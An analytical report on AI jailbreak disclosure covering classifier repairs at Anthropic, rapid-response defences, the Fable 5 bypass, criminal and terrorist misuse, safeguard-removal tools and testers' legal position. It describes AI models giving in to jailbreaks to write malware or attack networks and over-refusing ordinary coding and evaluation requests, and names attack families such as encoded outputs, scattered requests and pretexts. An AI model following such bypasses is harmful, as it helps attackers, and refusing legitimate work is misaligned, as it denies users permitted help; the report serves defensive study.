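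Graders would also need access that a published scale can't provide. In June, they could have addressed the gap in Anthropic's comparison by running Amazon's technique on Fable 5 with code at several levels of difficulty. Testing Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model and fewer safeguards, would have shown roughly the most the technique could unlock. The graders could have given the same tasks to the other models in Anthropic's comparison, with the same number of attempts, and had specialists check the results without knowing which model produced them. The bypass was serious if Fable 5 found hard flaws that only Mythos 5 could also find, but Anthropic was right if Fable 5 succeeded only where Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 did.

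A rating of zero should require more evidence than any other because it ends the scoring. If the technique failed on all 20 difficult tasks in a test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. An assessor with only that result should give a provisional rating and keep testing.

Speed is the hardest requirement to meet. The government imposed its controls three days after Fable 5 came out, and a careful comparison could take longer than that. Graders could prepare by testing the comparison models on a standard set of tasks before each major release, so that they would only have to run the reported technique when someone reports a bypass. They could then publish the rating, the comparison tools and their reasons within days, and keep the technique confidential.

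## Whether bypass findings lead to better guardrails

Blocking one reported prompt is easy, but a repair improves a guardrail only if it stops more harmful requests without blocking many more harmless ones, and if it still works when the attacker changes the wording. People who argue about how to handle bypass reports mostly assume that developers can use them to improve guardrails, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Anthropic has published enough about one family of classifiers to check both conditions, at least roughly, over three rounds of testing. Much less evidence is available for most other products.

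### From a report to a repair

A developer that acts on a bypass report has to do roughly the following:

1. Reproduce the bypass on the version the finder used, enough times to learn how often it works.
2. Find the layer that failed, which may be the model's refusal training, a classifier or the software that connects them.
3. Generate variants by having a language model apply the technique to other harmful requests and disguise them in related ways.
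4. Retrain the classifier on those variants, mixed with harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to block everything that looks similar.
5. Run old attacks again, because retraining can reopen gaps that earlier repairs had closed.
6. Measure false positives on ordinary traffic. Developers can do this in a "shadow" deployment, in which the new classifier scores real requests but blocks none.
7. Deploy the new classifier.
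8. Invite testers to attack the repaired system, since they will now look for whatever the repair missed.

A developer that misidentifies the failed layer can waste all the later work on a fix. In Anthropic's first large test of its classifiers, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, traced it to a programming error that let the system send the user up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Because the classifier had worked correctly, retraining it would have achieved nothing, but correcting the code removes the flaw completely.

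Measuring false positives shows whether a classifier has improved or only become stricter. To compare the old and new classifiers fairly, the developer sets both to the same false positive rate and counts the attacks that get past each.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. One rule might permit explanations of school chemistry and another forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each rule. Software then translates and paraphrases them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers are trained on the results. This makes repairs easier. When testers find a new kind of attack, the developer can add a rule or a style of rewriting and generate new training data.

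The January 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier that could stop an answer partway. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to find one technique that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

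None of the testers' 113 reports contained all ten answers, even when an answer counted with only half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a technique that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. The results support this objection. Nine reports had more than six answers that met the half-detail standard. Anthropic later described a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority" of questions in a field, and all nine would qualify by that description. More reassuringly, none of the 113 reports had more than five answers as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

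Anthropic learned as much from the testers about its grading as about its classifiers. In the most successful reports, testers mainly reworded questions to sound harmless or obtained very long answers that earned points from the automated judge for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the judge had been the weakest component.

They then built an updated version of the classifiers, mainly to reduce refusals and computing costs. They added many rules about permitted content, reset the thresholds, used more styles of rewriting and switched to a smaller model. In automated tests on chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

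No outside testers attacked the updated version for the paper, so the 4.4% figure and the thousands of hours of testing come from different systems. The 0.38-point figure also applies only to rules on chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of rules, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), records 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline, and paid $55,000 in total for the four winning entries.

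Participants had one important advantage over a real attacker, because an automated judge told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it says that in normal use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and then retrain the classifiers. The challenge therefore measured how long one fixed version lasted against several hundred people, and did not test the repair process.

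The successful participants encoded their requests or the answers, replaced dangerous words with harmless ones, used role-play, or tried to override the system's instructions. Encoded answers and replaced words later became a main target of Anthropic's redesign. Anthropic had promised to use the findings in future versions, but it attributes the redesign to "additional adversarial testing" without naming the challenge. The challenge probably contributed, though outsiders can't tell how much.

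### What changed in the successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that got past the earlier classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through innocent-looking material and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to answer in disguised language. Both work because one classifier checks only the request and the other checks only the answer. Nothing in the request looks clearly harmful, and the answer makes sense only to someone who knows the code.

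Anthropic responded by replacing the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This was a direct response to what testers had found, but it needed 50% more computing than the old pair. The remaining changes made it affordable. In the final system, a linear probe watches every exchange. The probe multiplies the numbers that the model has already computed by a set of learned weights and adds them up, which costs almost nothing. Only exchanges that look suspicious to the probe, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to the exchange classifier, and the system then combines both scores:

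final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The average computation per exchange is therefore little more than 5.5% of what it would be if the classifier ran on every exchange. The combination also catches more attacks than two ordinary classifiers together, because the probe and the classifier tend to miss different attacks.

| | Prototype, January 2025 | Updated version, January 2025 | Public challenge, February 2025 | Successor, January 2026 |
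|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Separate input and output classifiers | The same, using a smaller model | Input and output classifiers, fixed for the week | Probe, then exchange classifier |
| Human testing | About 4,720 hours | None | About 3,700 hours | 1,736 hours |
| Attack success, before and after | 14% to 0.5% on a sample of testers' prompts | 86% to 4.4% on automated attacks | No rate; four winning entries among 339 participants | 0.019 to 0.005 serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts |
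| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points added | No separate figure | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing | High, but no figure | 23.7% | No separate figure | About 1% |

The success rates in the table come from different attacks and are in different units, so only the two figures within a cell are comparable. For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues counted a bypass as serious if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers had found 13 such bypasses in 695,000 attempts on the old system, and they found one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. That bypass came after 30 hours of work and did not answer all eight questions.

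One bypass is too few to establish the successor's bypass rate. Even if the successor were no better than the old design, it would do this well by chance about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger when it includes two intermediate systems that also used exchange classifiers. Testers found eight serious bypasses in 993,000 attempts across the three systems, and a difference this large from the old design would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. The real uncertainty is greater because the systems protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests.

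Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in one of the intermediate systems, where the paid testers had found none, though it took them considerable effort and automated tools. The paid testers' failure to find one in the successor therefore doesn't show that experts would fail too.

False positives fell by less than Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests. That summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% figure represents 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. The later paper gives a rate of 0.073% for the older design, which makes the drop about a third. Even so, the successor seems to stop more attacks while refusing slightly fewer requests and using far less compute. On a fair comparison, testers' findings did lead to a better guardrail here.

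Eleven months passed between the challenge and the paper on the successor, though Anthropic may have blocked particular techniques much sooner.

### Training on a few examples

Redesigning a system takes too long when people are already using a bypass. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a faster method. They accepted that some attacks would always get through, and studied how well a developer could block a whole family of attacks after seeing one or a few examples.

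Researchers took six known attack strategies and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote about 1,000 imitations of it for other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input classifier on the imitations and on harmless conversations. The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by an average of 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for variants the classifier had never seen, such as ones that used a different code or an extra layer of disguise.

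Much of the improvement came from the imitations. After training without them, the average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12%, compared with about 1.3% after training with the full 1,000. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, but this was easier to achieve because the classifier had trained on conversations from the same collection as the test.

Peng and colleagues also tried a repair that needed fewer resources, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the system to block. Patterns written after one example reduced the success of familiar attacks at least fifteenfold but were much less effective on the unseen variants. A developer who tested only the original technique would have judged both repairs highly effective.

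This experiment is good evidence that a few reports can be enough to block many related attacks. However, the unseen variants were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to defeat the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that evade it. Their defence also checks only the request, so it might miss the disguised requests that later got past Anthropic's input classifier.

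Rapid response works only if the developer notices the bypass before a malicious user gains much from it. The repair comes too late if a single answer could cause a catastrophe, but if an attacker needs weeks of help, as OpenAI hypothesises for biological weapons, a repair within days could interrupt the project.

The method has since become one part of a larger defence. Peng worked on both later papers on Anthropic's classifiers. The first also used a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of known ones. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists rapid-response protocols alongside classifiers and monitors as layers of protection around a model. Developers have published little about how quickly they respond in practice.

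### The Fable 5 repair

The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5 led to one of the few fixes whose timing is public. Anthropic announced a retrained classifier on 30 June 2026, 18 days after US export controls led it to suspend the model. Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through in the rest is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

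The repair was fast, but the announcement doesn't show that it was good. The 99% refers to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no results for variants and no figure for the additional false positives. Because harmful requests are so rare, even a small rise in the false positive rate could affect many more programmers than attackers.

The value of the repair depends on how severe the bypass was, which is still disputed. If the technique allowed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, blocking it prevented little harm and made the product worse for people who fix software.

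Fable 5's filters were already almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model before its suspension because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older Opus 4.8.

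Developers can also improve a guardrail by making it block fewer harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes Anthropic's work on its biology classifier to let more legitimate research through. It explains that harmless and harmful requests can look alike because scientists sometimes have to produce the dangerous compound that causes a disease to study a treatment. No bounty programme described so far pays for reports of wrongly blocked requests, though they are as useful for this work as reports of bypasses.

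### Progress in some fields and neglect in others

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from most leading developers, so its results depend less on one company's choices. Davies, who described this work in December 2025, measured progress by how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak. This took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse, though the team still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

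This comparison is rough. The team used a public attack it already knew on the first model, so the 10 minutes mostly measure how long it took to apply that attack. The Institute doesn't name the two models, but the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the change an improvement "between model generations", which suggests successive models from one developer. If they came from different companies, some of the difference may be between the companies rather than an improvement over time, since Davies also found that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. But his team also got better at attacking over time, so the increase may understate how much the safeguards improved.

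Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. In a competition run with Gray Swan, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack, so a developer can't rely on a more intelligent model being safer. Davies's team reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and helped them with repairs, so outside findings had some part in the improvement. However, his figures don't separate the effect of those findings from the effect of the companies' own work.

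The investment has also been narrow. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. This helps explain a much gloomier result from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *Dark LLMs* (2025) argues that commercial models' safeguards are proving insufficient, and mentions bomb-making, money laundering and hacking among the dangerous knowledge models can absorb. Landymore reports in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* that the researchers found that a technique discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models.

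The researchers, Michael Fire and Lior Rokach, contacted the developers and called the response "underwhelming". Some companies never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes. Landymore gives neither a success rate nor the number of models affected, so readers can't judge from this finding how common such delays are. It does show that publishing a technique doesn't reliably lead to a repair. The finding also predates the Institute's talk and several newer safeguards, so it is weak evidence about the best-protected products of 2026.

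FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026, along with its ranking of four models, to try to get the slower companies to catch up. The standard sets out a basic set of popular jailbreak techniques, and ways to combine them, that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI built it entirely from defences that at least one major developer already uses. A model that falls short can be broken by attacks that a competitor already stops, though meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI products, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

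*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. The attacks are almost certain to belong to known classes, because FAR.AI built them from known techniques. The claim that defences exist has better support, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same attacks that broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But there are no results for harmless requests, so a company that copies the stronger systems may also end up refusing more of those. The ranking still weakens the argument that nobody can fix the worst failures, because some companies already know how to block these attacks. The others either lack that knowledge or haven't acted on it.

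### One wording or a whole class

A repair stops a class of bypasses when it removes the reason they work. The exchange classifier came closer to this than any list of blocked phrases could, because it gave the system information that the old classifiers lacked. An attacker who invents a new code still has to explain it to the model somewhere in the conversation, and the exchange classifier can read the explanation. Testers still found a universal jailbreak of the first exchange classifier, but it took about 100 hours, compared with an average of 27 hours for universal jailbreaks of the older design.

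A developer can more easily block a whole class of bypasses when few honest users make the same kind of request. Few people need a chatbot to answer in a private code that hides the meaning from a filter, so Anthropic could train its first input classifier to block such requests outright. But programmers routinely ask a model to fix code, as Amazon's researchers did. A classifier that blocked all of these requests would stop that class of bypasses but make the product useless for its main purpose. The developer has to separate harmful from harmless uses of the same words, so the repair is likely to be narrower or to block more harmless requests.

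Outsiders can find out whether a repair blocks a whole class of attack or only certain wordings by testing three sets of prompts, each less similar to the original report than the last. Suppose a technique obtained answers to 30 of 40 harmful requests before the repair. Afterwards, the original wording works on none of them, and variants generated by the developer work on one. Testers who haven't seen the training data then write new variants of the same idea, and these work on 18. The developer has blocked only the original wording and close variants of it, although its own tests would show a nearly perfect repair. If the testers' variants had worked on only two requests, the repair would probably cover most of the class.

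Testing the classifier with harmless questions in the same disguise would show whether it now blocks everything in that disguise. That may be acceptable if the disguise is a secret code, but it would be a poor result if the disguise is a request to fix software.

### The data that would settle it

There is no public record of how long developers take to repair bypasses. Only a few cases have dates, and they are unusual. OpenAI took no more than 45 days to mitigate the ChatGPT bypass that CERT/CC handled, and Anthropic took 18 days over Fable 5 while its product was off the market. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how they compare.

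A useful record would contain, for each report:

- the dates on which the developer received it, reproduced the bypass and deployed a repair
- the success rate of the original technique and of new variants before the repair, just after it and six months later
- the false positive rate before and after
- whether the finder was an employee, a paid tester, a government or a member of the public
- which other companies had the same weakness, and when each of them repaired it

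Developers could publish all of this without revealing any prompts. They would have to include unresolved reports, because an average over completed repairs alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a company receives ten reports and repairs six of them, after 4, 7, 10, 18, 40 and 90 days. The other four are still open after 200 days. The median for the completed repairs is 14 days, but the median for all ten reports is 65. A company could also lower the median for completed repairs by abandoning its hardest cases.

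Repair times alone still wouldn't show that the reports caused the improvement, since developers find many weaknesses themselves. An experiment could separate the two. A testing organisation that has found 40 minor bypasses of a product could report 20 of them at once, chosen at random, and hold back the others for 60 days before testing all 40 again. If the average success rate falls from 80% to 10% for the reported bypasses and from 80% to 50% for the rest, the reports account for a drop of 40 percentage points:

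effect of reporting = (80 − 10) − (80 − 50) = 40

Researchers could not responsibly withhold a dangerous bypass for such an experiment, so the result would apply directly only to minor ones. The experiment would also understate the value of good repairs. A developer that blocks a whole class of bypasses after one report will also block some of the withheld techniques, and researchers would count that as improvement that would have happened without the report.

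## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a bypass helps defenders more than attackers if it leads to faster or wider repairs that prevent more harm than attackers do with the bypass, both before those repairs and on systems that nobody repairs. This depends on how fast developers respond, how many other models the technique works on, whether attackers would have found it anyway, and how much it helps them.

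### The balance of harm

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, listed the factors that decide whether publishing AI research does more for attackers or for defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the technique themselves or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain little if they already knew of the problem, if no good fix exists, or if the fix is slow to reach the people who need it. For a bypass of one model, the main factors fit into a simple formula:

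net benefit of publishing = a × (S − P) − e × P − L

Here, *a* is the daily harm from attackers who have the technique anyway, and *e* is the extra daily harm from those who learn it from the publication. *S* is the number of days until a repair if the finder does not publish, and *P* is the number if the finder does. *L* is the extra harm to systems that are never repaired. The invented figures below leave out *L*, and including it could only make publication look worse.

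| | a | e | S | P | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer would otherwise notice the bypass late | 1 | 3 | 90 | 15 | +30 |
| A private report would also lead to a repair | 1 | 3 | 20 | 15 | −40 |
| Few attackers know the technique | 0.2 | 3 | 90 | 15 | −30 |
| Publication does not speed up the repair | 1 | 3 | 90 | 90 | −270 |

Publishing immediately works best where private reports fail, as in the first row. All the harms grow with how much the bypass helps an attacker, so if the model's answers are no better than an internet search, publishing hardly affects security. If the technique works on several models, the finder has to add up the results for all of them, and one unresponsive developer can outweigh several that respond quickly.

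Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking of misuse such as faked voices, which exploits people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. A bypass of a commercial chatbot is easier to deal with because the developer can update the system for every user at once. But such repairs are often partial, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that publication does less good the harder a flaw is to fix.

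Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes made by researchers, that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Whether attackers would discover the technique themselves does matter, because publication helps them less if they would. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a technique but not to find it, and that group includes almost everyone when the technique is a prompt that works when pasted in.

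### What the cases of misuse establish

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, July 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim. Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells network security. In March, Trim posted a free tutorial on a Russian-language crime forum, with six techniques for getting Claude Opus to write malware. On 21 June, Trim introduced an automated service that scans websites for flaws and uses Claude Opus 4.8 on the critical ones. Trim claimed to have bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4, offered free keys to the first fifty testers, and was looking for partners to help make money from the service.

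Maor's research is good evidence that a criminal taught jailbreaking and marketed a product built on it, but much weaker evidence of harm. Trim is the source of the claim that one technique works 90% of the time, and Maor identifies no paying customer or victim. The service also includes 14 ordinary scanning tools, so it is unclear how much the jailbroken model adds. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) relies on the same research. Some caution about the whole market is sensible, since Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that some criminal AI services are little more than public models repackaged at inflated prices.

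Maor does not trace any of the six techniques to published research. The closest link to public material is a leaked Fable 5 system prompt that Trim claimed to have adapted. Pliny had posted an alleged copy of it in June, but Maor does not establish where Trim got the prompt. Trim used it with a different model. Knowledge of the prompt would not switch off Fable 5's separate classifiers.

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they said foreign trainers, some linked to Islamic State, gave commanders laptops and taught them to jailbreak chatbots. Both main factions set up AI units. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that members got past refusals with simple pretexts, such as research for a film, or switched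 to another company's model.

Former members of rival factions described the training similarly, which makes their accounts credible. But the study relies on what they remembered and chose to tell, and it doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or test current safeguards. Most of the AI use dates from 2024, and the companies claim to have improved their safeguards since. Summaries of the study also differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026.

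None of these accounts links the training to a published study. The trainers may have learned from public sources, but the film pretext is so well known that withholding one more paper about it would have changed nothing. Withholding a new and stronger technique could make a difference, because fighters who can apply a method but depend on outsiders to supply it are close to the group that Shevlane and Dafoe expect to gain most from publication.

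Attackers also find bypasses themselves. ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, reports that a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on security topics within a day of its release, and shared the method. That is only the user's claim, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Some attackers therefore probably already know the common cyber bypasses. They are much less likely to know a universal biology jailbreak that takes specialists hours to find, so publishing one before the developer fixes it would increase the danger more.

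### What secrecy costs

Keeping quiet can help an attacker's bypasses keep working. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that some people who discover a jailbreak hoard it so that they can use it before AI companies close the loophole. People who sell jailbreaks have the same incentive. Group-IB, a security company, describes a subscription service for jailbreak prompts that released a new version within weeks of someone flagging the old one.

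If a researcher finds a technique that criminals are keeping secret and tells nobody, the criminals can go on using it. Reporting it privately to the developer could stop them, provided the developer acts. LayerX, a security firm, told Anthropic that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences, but the loophole was still open weeks later. The Indian Express explains that closing it might also stop companies from testing their own networks. Publicity can warn potential victims, but it is unlikely to speed up a repair that the developer has decided would do more harm than good.

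Secrecy also hurts defenders when a technique works on many models. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by phrasing requests as poetry. Announcing the general technique let every developer test its own models, including companies that do not answer private reports. The announcement did not guarantee that developers would run those tests. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that a published technique still worked on many models after seven months.

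Ineffective reporting channels can also lead to the uncontrolled publication that secrecy is meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated finders may publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. They compare this with an independent researcher's recent release of six Microsoft flaws.

Publishing a bypass speeds up repair only if someone works on a fix. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that academic incentives favour attacks, because a surprising failure makes a clear paper, while a defence may look worthless once someone breaks it. A published bypass may therefore lead more people to improve the attack than to work on stopping it.

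### Tools for models that anyone can download

People can use a released tool, unlike a published finding, without understanding how it works. This difference matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from the model itself instead of using prompts to get around them. The creator of one public tool for this told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2026).

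Developers can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The developer of a commercial chatbot can change a classifier overnight or suspend an account, but a downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, where the developer has no classifier, no logs and no way to install an update. The old version stays in circulation even after the developer releases a safer one. The Record mentions criminal tools built on Mixtral, an open model that criminals can host themselves. The harm on unrepaired systems, L in the formula above, continues for as long as people find the model useful.

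Developers of open models mostly have to put defences in place before release. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data of its GPT-OSS models so that attackers would have less to unlock. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that this could leave a model "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use.

Releasing tools that remove a model's safeguards can also help defenders. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) offer one in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* for evaluating the hidden dangers of open models, arguing that bad actors can already subvert the safeguards trivially. A developer who knows what a model can do without its safeguards can decide not to release it. Gleave, one of the toolkit's creators, opposes immediate publication of commercial jailbreaks. These positions are consistent if the safeguards are already easy to remove, because the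 toolkit then gives attackers little extra help.

GitHub, which hosts the tool in the Financial Times report, allows code that people could use to develop malware or exploits because it has educational value and "provides a net benefit to the security community". This reasoning is strong for software flaws that owners can patch, but weaker for a tool that works on copies nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against this kind of borrowing from computer security.

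Download counts do not measure crime, since many people want an unrestricted model for fiction or out of curiosity. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that referred to 61 uncensored models. These listings confirm criminal interest, but the search would miss private use.

Bypassing a commercial model's guardrails also gives attackers an advantage only until open models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report* update puts open models less than a year behind the leading closed models. Delaying publication by several months can therefore avoid much of the harm, unless the technique also works on the developer's next, more capable model.

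### Degrees of disclosure

A finder can publish some parts of a bypass and withhold others. Each row of the table adds to the one before.

| What the finder publishes | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Its existence, with the model and success rate | Customers can take precautions and governments can ask about a repair | A hint about which model to target |
| The family of technique | Other developers can write variants and test their own models | A direction to search in, unless the family is already well known |
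| A redacted example | Developers can see how the technique is put together | Much of the design, which a skilled attacker may be able to complete |
| The full prompt | Anyone can reproduce the result and check whether a repair blocks that wording | A working bypass that needs almost no skill |
| An automated tool | Developers can test many variants after each repair | Possibly new bypasses when the developer blocks the old ones |

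In the rows below the second, most of the defensive benefit goes to developers and testers, who can receive the material privately. Publishing full prompts and tools therefore needs a stronger justification, such as evidence that the technique is already so widely known that attackers would learn nothing new.

Published studies vary widely in what they withhold. The GAO and FAR.AI kept their successful prompts private. *ADVERSA* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the framings that worked, such as an academic context. It withholds the exact prompts and two of the harmful objectives, but researchers can request the full materials. *SRTJ* (2026) describes its attack strategies abstractly and partly redacts its examples.

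*ADVERSA* notified no developer before publication because the attack families were already known. That is hard to reconcile with its reason for withholding the prompts, that their exact wording could help attackers. If so, the wording could also help developers, and sending it to them would have taken little effort.

*Moral Combat* (2026) explains how its attack hides harmful intent behind moral questions, and argues that transparency motivates developers to build better guardrails. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) reports that its researchers contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in January 2026. Disclosure was still under way when they submitted the paper, yet they provide a database of attack features and prompt templates. Notifying a developer protects the public only if the developer has time to act before attackers get the same material.

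*Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), the most open of these studies, releases jailbreak prompts, attack code and model outputs so that others can reproduce its comparisons, and acknowledges that this could make bypasses easier. It paraphrases harmful details in its examples, but this offers limited protection because the prompts and outputs are available separately.

Researchers who bypass guardrails for some other purpose may not treat the bypass as a finding. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers on AI agents that hack. Of these, 39% released their code, another 11% printed offensive prompts without the full code, and only 7% explicitly withheld or restricted access for security reasons. Nine papers used a guardrail bypass, and none mentioned reporting it to the model's provider. Some researchers may have reported it without saying so, but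 going by the papers alone, attackers could learn from this work while developers received no direct warning.

### The data that would decide the matter

Developers' logs contain much of the missing evidence. When a researcher reports a technique, the developer could search earlier conversations for it. If 30 of 50 reported techniques had appeared in suspicious accounts before they were reported, secrecy would offer much less protection than its supporters assume. The developer would have to search promptly, because if it keeps conversations for only 30 days, it can't check older ones.

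The developer could then count how many suspicious accounts use the technique before and after publication. It would have to exclude curious users and testers, who cause a surge of attempts but little harm. Suppose four suspicious accounts a week use a technique before publication and 60 do afterwards. If each does the same harm, the extra harm, e, is 14 times the original harm, a. Even with no unrepaired systems, publication then helps only if it makes the repair more than 15 times as fast:

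S / P > 1 + e / a = 15

If a private report would get a flaw fixed in 30 days, it would be better than publication unless publication got the flaw fixed in less than two days. The result would differ for a technique that most attackers already had. Comparing publications that describe only a family of techniques with those that include a full prompt would show how much the extra detail matters.

Investigations of actual misuse could supply the rest of the evidence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to assess how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. If developers also recorded whether each attacker had invented the bypass, bought it, learned it on a forum or copied it from a paper, outsiders could see how often published research contributed. Downloaded models have no central logs, so investigators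 would have to rely on seized computers, forum posts and interviews like Juelich's.

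## Who may run these tests and under what duties

An outsider who tests a commercial guardrail usually breaks the developer's rules with the first harmful request. The usage policy lists what customers may not ask for, and the terms of service make it part of the contract, so the developer can close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited jailbreaks. Terms may also forbid "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, would cover any automated bypass tool. Longpre and Appel warn that this ban can deter people from looking for flaws.

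Staff and invited testers have the developer's permission. Everyone else relies on its tolerance or on legal protection, which has large gaps.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who obtain information they are allowed to access do not exceed their access merely because their purpose is improper. The ruling probably helps a tester who sends jailbreak prompts through a valid account. It helps less after a ban, because a tester who opens a new account can hardly claim that the company still permits access.

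Criminal charges are less likely because the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, which it defines as testing designed to avoid harm and done mainly to promote security or safety. But testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

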